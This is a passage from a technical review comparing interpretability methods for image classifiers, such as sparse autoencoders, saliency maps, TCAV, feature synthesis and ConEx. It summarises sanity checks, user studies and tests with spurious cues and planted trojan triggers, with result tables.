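An untrained image network would probably behave similarly. Its random filters respond to edges and colours, so an autoencoder could find features that people would label "green" or "vertical edge". These labels would not be evidence that the network had learned to recognise anything.

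In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Autoencoders may therefore miss rare cues, such as a scanner artefact.

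They then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B while keeping part of each one random. The results below are for a variant of TopK.

| Autoencoder | Variance reproduced | Accuracy of one feature in detecting a concept | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions in the decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
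| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing gives 0.50 in the third column. The last column measures whether changing the codes can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. No single random baseline matches the trained autoencoder in every column. Korznikov and colleagues write that their random baselines match trained autoencoders, based on taking the best baseline for each test.

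The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. Each direction it learns must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start r. The direction 0.8r + 0.6t meets this condition, and if t is a true feature perpendicular to r, the direction also has a similarity of 0.6 with t. The autoencoder can therefore learn a good deal within this limit. But with a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with t, the accuracy for detecting concepts was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. These scores are therefore still weak evidence of meaningful features.

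For vision models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders only by eye, looking at photographs that activated their features on four layers of CLIP. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and trained features did not always differ sharply from random ones.

### Predicting activations from a label

A good label should let someone predict how strongly the feature will respond to a new image. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with a language model and with people. They divided each image into 16 squares and had the model LLaVA describe each square. A Gemma language model read the descriptions and activations for five images that activated a feature strongly, then stated what the feature stood for. It used this statement to predict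 the activations on ten other images, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

The test covered 27 combinations of autoencoder, dataset and vision model. The models were DINOv2, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and a standard vision transformer. All the autoencoders reproduced 89–99% of the variance, but the average prediction scores were much lower.

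| Autoencoder | Range of average prediction scores |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.28–0.43 |

Shuffling the descriptions in a test with one autoencoder lowered the average score to about −0.01, so the predictions do depend on what the images show. However, a low score does not always mean a bad feature, because each square is 56 pixels wide and covers at least a dozen of the network's patches, and LLaVA may not mention the detail that matters.

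In the user study, 16 people tried the same task for two features, using the images instead of the descriptions. Most recognised that the features stood for branches and water. Their predictions had an average correlation with the actual activations of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for Gemma. Across 14 images, the scores of people and Gemma had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

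So people can predict some features moderately well from what they have in common. But Gemma scored far higher on these two features than the average for any of the 27 combinations, and the study can't show how people would do with a typical feature.

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the prediction score with the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. The two scores did not correlate, and neither correlated strongly with how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations. An autoencoder that does well on one of these measures may therefore do poorly on another. The monosemanticity scores were between 0.0004 and 0.11. The paper that introduced the measure reported scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.6, but for autoencoders trained on whole images instead of patches.

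## Saliency maps and representation-based methods on the same tasks

When Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, they wrote that earlier research had called the reliability of saliency maps into question, and that highlighting regions of an input gives only limited insight into a network's internal representations. To support the first point, they cited the randomisation tests, the test that shifts the input, the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, and a paper on attention weights. None of the cited papers tests a saliency map and a concept direction on the same task.

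The second criticism is true of RISE, which doesn't use the classifier's internal representations, but it matters only to someone who wants to know about those representations. A hospital that wants to know whether a classifier depends on the lung or on a label in the corner of the X-ray is asking which parts of the image affect the output.

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and argue that researchers should study patterns of activity across many units, not single neurons or circuits. They compare a neural network to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following single molecules. One of their main arguments is that networks often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. This shows that layers can partly substitute for one another, but not that a concept direction explains a decision. Such redundancy also makes it harder to interpret experiments that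 remove directions.

They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to understand leaves out rare cases, which is where failures tend to occur. This counts against concept directions too, because a TCAV score reduces a whole class to one number and so leaves out more rare cases than a set of heat maps does. Hendrycks is a co-author of the representation engineering paper. The successes that the essay lists, such as making models more honest or removing dangerous knowledge, come from controlling models rather than from explaining why a classifier mistook a sheep for a cow.

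### The case for maps

Unlike TCAV, a saliency map doesn't require a list of concepts, and unlike a sparse autoencoder, it doesn't produce thousands of features that someone has to label. RISE also works without access to the network's internals, which all the representation-based methods need.

The best-known success of heat maps came in 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues used them to find that a classifier recognised horses partly by a watermark on the photographs. Someone testing a list of concepts such as "mane", "hooves" and "saddle" would have missed the watermark. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites this result and an earlier one, in which LIME's developers showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

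These cases show that a map can expose a spurious cue, but not how often it does. In both, the cue was visible, appeared in the inspected images, and looked out of place to a person. Adebayo and colleagues contrasted these successes with several user studies in which people struggled to find such cues, and ran their own experiments to resolve the conflict.

### Photographs with captions

Kim and colleagues compared TCAV with saliency maps on networks they had trained on captioned photographs. TCAV scores broadly matched how much each network relied on the picture instead of the caption. Kim and colleagues recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to test whether people could learn the same thing from saliency maps.

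Each worker judged one network, trained with captions that were either always correct or always random. The worker did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and said how confident they were.

The workers identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time. With 300 judgements, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so this is statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Workers were about as likely to be highly confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods led people to the right answer, the other did not.

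The comparison favours TCAV in one respect, because Kim and colleagues judged TCAV by its scores but the saliency maps by how people interpreted them. They could have added up the map values inside the caption and compared the total with that for the rest of the image, or shown the TCAV scores to workers as well.

Their ground truth is also weaker than it looks. They removed the captions and checked whether accuracy stayed high. High accuracy shows that the picture is enough for a correct answer, but not that the caption matters less, because if each is enough on its own, removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged. For the network trained with reliable captions, workers rated the caption as more important for cabs, and they may have been partly right. The network trained with random captions is a better test, because its captions carried no useful information. Workers who saw its maps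 for cabs found no clear difference in importance between the picture and the caption.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues took hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a spurious cue to the training images of a single class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of these images moved to the class with the cue, and normal if fewer than 10% did so for every cue and class.

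They then compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They measured the match with structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

| Method | Hands: network uses tag | Hands: ignores tag | Knees: uses tag | Knees: ignores tag | Dogs: uses tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
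| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation has the highest values in the "uses tag" columns, and Adebayo and colleagues call it the best method for a known cue. But it also has the highest values where the network ignores the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map came closer to the ideal when the network ignored the tag than when it used it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

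Some of the resemblance may come from the structural similarity measure, which equals 1 wherever both maps are zero, so any map that leaves most of the image dark gets a high value. A network that counts as normal may also respond to the tag a little, as long as the tag rarely changes the predicted class.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may only have images without it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of a spurious and a normal network on ordinary images. The similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for the first three methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that nobody would notice the problem from the maps. On their own scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so most of these maps did differ. But the engineer has only one network and can't make this comparison, and the maps of two normal networks might differ just as much. A simpler and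 better argument for their conclusion is that no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to score all types of explanation on the same scale. But even if explanations differ measurably between a model that relies on spurious cues and a normal one, someone who has only one model still has to notice that something is wrong.

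Every map failed on the blurred background. Real cues can be just as diffuse. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network that detected hip fractures partly from the type of scanner, which affects the whole image, so a map has no specific region to highlight.

When Adebayo and colleagues included the cue as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When they left the cue out, the scores of the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. A third approach, which ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, returned more images with the cue when the network relied on it. But these images belong to the class that the network predicted, so someone who doesn't know about the cue might take them as a sign that the network is working properly.

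### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the explanations on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one of the two groups about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

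| Explanation shown | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Only people given both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. This is the best evidence that a concept method helps people more than a saliency map does, but it applies only to a cue that somebody already suspects.

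Even without a warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the differences from the group without explanations were statistically significant. But a rating of 3 is neutral and might not stop anyone from using a faulty classifier. Small differences between these medians also deserve caution, because people who had the warning but no explanation rated the spurious model above the normal one.

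### Planted faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, point out that interpretability tools have found few previously unknown faults. The team planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 by changing a small share of its training images. A trojan is a fault that makes the network give a wrong answer when a particular trigger appears. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face that makes the network label any image "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork.

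For saliency maps, they used only the pasted pictures, because these have a clear outline. They applied 16 methods to 100 images that contained a trigger and measured the correlation between each map and the trigger's outline. They tested a VGG19 as well as the ResNet50. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector that ignores the network. Plain gradients, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two other methods that change parts of the input beat it only slightly on average.

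RISE was not among the 16 methods tested. It would probably have done well, both because five of the six methods that change the input beat the edge detector on average, while only one of the gradient-based methods did, and because the triggers were about 64 pixels wide in training, the width of two cells in a RISE mask. Occlusion may have had an advantage because it covers squares and the triggers were square. Casper and colleagues warn that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

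A faithful map can still have a low correlation. If the network recognises the smiley by its mouth alone, the map should highlight only the mouth. A map that perfectly marks one quarter of a 64-pixel trigger in a 224-pixel image has a correlation of 0.48 with the full outline.

The study mainly concerns feature synthesis, which creates images that push the network towards a chosen class and doesn't require any images with the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own on 1,000 people. Participants used the synthesised images to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method led to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked in general for triggers that were styles.

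Two of these methods visualised units inside the network that raised the target class's score, and they helped people less than visualising the class score itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network detects a trigger through patterns across many units, and that images of single units distract from the trigger. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for patterns over single units, although Casper and colleagues did not test a concept direction.

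One of the new methods, SNAFUE, does use the network's representations:

1. Synthesise ten small patches that push the network towards the wrong class.
2. Record the activations for these patches in the layer before the class scores.
3. Search about 265,000 pieces of real photographs for the ones with the most similar activations.
4. Paste the 300 best candidates into test images and keep the ten that raise the score of the wrong class most.

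It was among the four methods that did best on average. It also has a practical advantage, because people can describe a real photograph more easily than a synthetic pattern.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis achieves more than saliency maps with less information. The two results are hard to compare, because the saliency result is a correlation with an outline and the synthesis result is the share of correct answers in a multiple-choice test. The people in that test also chose from a list that included the right answer, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault would not have. Planted faults tend to be strong associations, so real ones may be harder to find.

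### Radiologists and other users

A team led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School compared saliency maps with expert judgement on chest X-rays, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. The team tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, on ten findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. For every combination of method and network architecture, they trained and combined 30 networks. Two radiologists outlined the findings to provide the reference, and three others outlined them again to show how well people agree with that reference.

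Grad-CAM came closest to the reference, but every method did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. Ridley reports that overlap was 24% lower on average, and 76.2% lower for what seems to be the worst individual finding. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid would explain much of that.

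A faithful map can miss the outline because the network uses something else, as in the example of the car on the road. A doctor with a single X-ray can't tell whether this has happened or the map is faulty, so Rajpurkar's conclusion that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions holds either way. Grad-CAM also matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, so it helps least when the network is uncertain, which is when a doctor would most want a check.

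Other kinds of explanation may help users as much as saliency maps do. Adebayo and colleagues describe a large 2021 user study in which the maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

*HIVE* (2021) tries to compare such different explanations fairly by giving people the same tasks with each. It covers Grad-CAM; BagNet, a network whose heat maps add up to the class score; and two networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples. One of these two, ProtoPNet, has ten examples for each of 200 bird species. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people differ greatly. It also objects that *HIVE* sorts the learned examples by class, although many of these networks don't work class by class, and hides how strongly each example was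 activated. A low rating may therefore reflect how the questionnaire presents the explanation.

### Maps for one concept at a time

Several methods try to show both which concept mattered and where it was in the image. Concept relevance propagation (2023) adds one step to LRP. As it propagates relevance from the class score back to the pixels, it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero at a chosen layer.

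Suppose the cow score for the black sheep has a relevance of 1, with 0.6 reaching a channel that responds to dark surfaces and 0.4 reaching one that responds to legs. The map for the dark-surface channel then distributes 0.6 over the dark coat, and the map for the leg channel distributes 0.4 over the legs. An ordinary LRP map would show only the sum of the two. The separate maps still depend on the choice of LRP rule, and a person has to name each channel from example images, which is difficult if the channel is polysemantic.

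For CLIP, it is possible to split up the image vector itself. Each attention head in each layer adds a contribution from each patch, so the match between an image and a text with vector t is

match = Σ c(l, h, i) · t + remainder,

where c(l, h, i) is the contribution of patch i through head h in layer l. The remainder comes from other parts of the network, and the formula leaves out a final rescaling. Adding up the terms for each patch gives a heat map for any phrase, such as "a dark animal". Adding them up for each head shows which heads matter, and a search through a list of phrases finds the ones that best describe what a head contributes.

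Unlike an attention map, this includes what each patch contributes as well as its weight, but it can still show evidence in the wrong place because information mixes between patches. The formula also counts only what a head adds directly to the final vector, not its effect on later layers. The list of phrases limits the names a head can be given, much as a list of concepts limits TCAV.

### ConEx

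ConEx, which Elisha and colleagues published in 2026, builds its own list of concepts for an image classifier. It has six steps:

1. A language model lists visible attributes of each class. For a green heron, these include yellow legs and a long sharp beak.
2. GroundedSAM, a separate model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, looks for each attribute in the images. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the class's images and pass a test of how well they cover the object.
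3. The concept direction is the average activation of 100 outlined examples minus the average for 100 outlined examples of other concepts.
4. ConEx averages this direction over all positions to get one weight per feature map, adds up the weighted feature maps and removes negative values. The result shows where the network detects the concept. This works like Grad-CAM, with the concept's weights in place of the averaged gradients.
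5. It multiplies this map by LRP relevance, so that a region stands out only if the concept is there and the region counts towards the class.
6. It blacks out the concept's region and measures how far the class probability falls. If the probability of "hornbill" drops from 0.8 to 0.6 without the beak, the beak gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The final map is the weighted sum over all concepts.

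Visual-TCAV requires more manual work because a person must choose the concepts and collect whole photographs of them. ConEx uses outlined segments, which should reduce the problem of stripes always appearing with grass in the photographs. Directions made from segments matched new examples of their concept better than directions made from whole images (average similarity 0.68 versus 0.59).

ConEx scored better on insertion and deletion than every saliency method in the comparison. These are some of the results for a ResNet50 on ImageNet, on a scale of 0 to 100. IIA is a gradient-based method from the same research group.

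| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 53.96 | 13.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 12.74 |
| IIA | 58.03 | 9.53 |
| ConEx | 59.11 | 8.49 |

RISE does worse than Grad-CAM here but did better in Petsiuk and colleagues' experiments, so the ranking depends on the set-up. Like RISE, ConEx has an advantage in the deletion test, because its last step blacks out regions. Replacing LRP with Grad-CAM in step 5 still gave an insertion score of 58.68, so most of the improvement over plain Grad-CAM comes from the concepts and their weights.

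ConEx also did better than RISE on *FunnyBirds*, a benchmark of artificial birds, scoring 0.64 for correctness against RISE's 0.54. For this test, however, Elisha and colleagues gave ConEx the birds' five body parts as its concepts, and the benchmark scores explanations by those same parts.

A more serious weakness is that ConEx takes its concepts from a language model. The model's description of a horse will include its mane, not a watermark in the corner of the photograph, and the second step favours attributes that cover the object. If a classifier relies on the watermark, ConEx will probably leave it out. That would be a failure for someone checking the classifier, because a faithful explanation has to show what the network uses. Elisha and colleagues, however, count the exclusion of spurious cues as a strength.

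In a user study, 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidate explanations. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD, two other concept methods. This shows that people can recognise the concepts, but not that the concepts match what the network uses. The study did not include ordinary saliency maps.

ConEx can't make maps for vision transformers, because attention mixes information from different patches, but it can still rank concepts for a whole class. Errors in GroundedSAM's outlines carry over into the concept directions. ConEx is also slower than Grad-CAM.

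### Which method for which task

Masking methods have the best support for locating the evidence a classifier uses. Occlusion found the planted triggers more reliably than any other map, and RISE is a closely related method. This support is limited to compact cues that a mask can cover. Saliency maps are a poor choice for finding cues such as a blurred background or the effect of a scanner.

TCAV has the best evidence that it can identify a cue the classifier relies on, if someone already suspects that cue. Its scores tracked how much the captioned networks relied on the captions, and it helped people reject the faulty dog classifier. ConEx and the other combined methods can also show where a cue is in the image, but they have not yet been shown to identify the right cue when the classifier relies on something outside the object.

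No method reliably finds a cue that nobody suspects. Heat maps have found one, the watermark, and remain a sensible first step when the images being inspected contain the cue. Feature synthesis can work without such images, but people using it missed the trigger more than half the time, even with eight options to choose from. TCAV's scores did not indicate a problem when Adebayo and colleagues left the cue off its list of concepts.

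Predicting how a classifier will behave on new images is the hardest task to do with an explanation alone. SNAFUE uses the similarity of internal activations to choose candidate image patches, but Casper and colleagues had to paste the patches into images and run the network to find out which ones worked. They tested 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes in a ResNet18 and found, for example, that adding a cat makes the network classify an envelope as a carton. For about 19% of the pairs, the best patch made the network assign at least half of the test images to the intended wrong class. For unrelated classes, such as clothes and traffic objects, only one of 1,000 patches did so.
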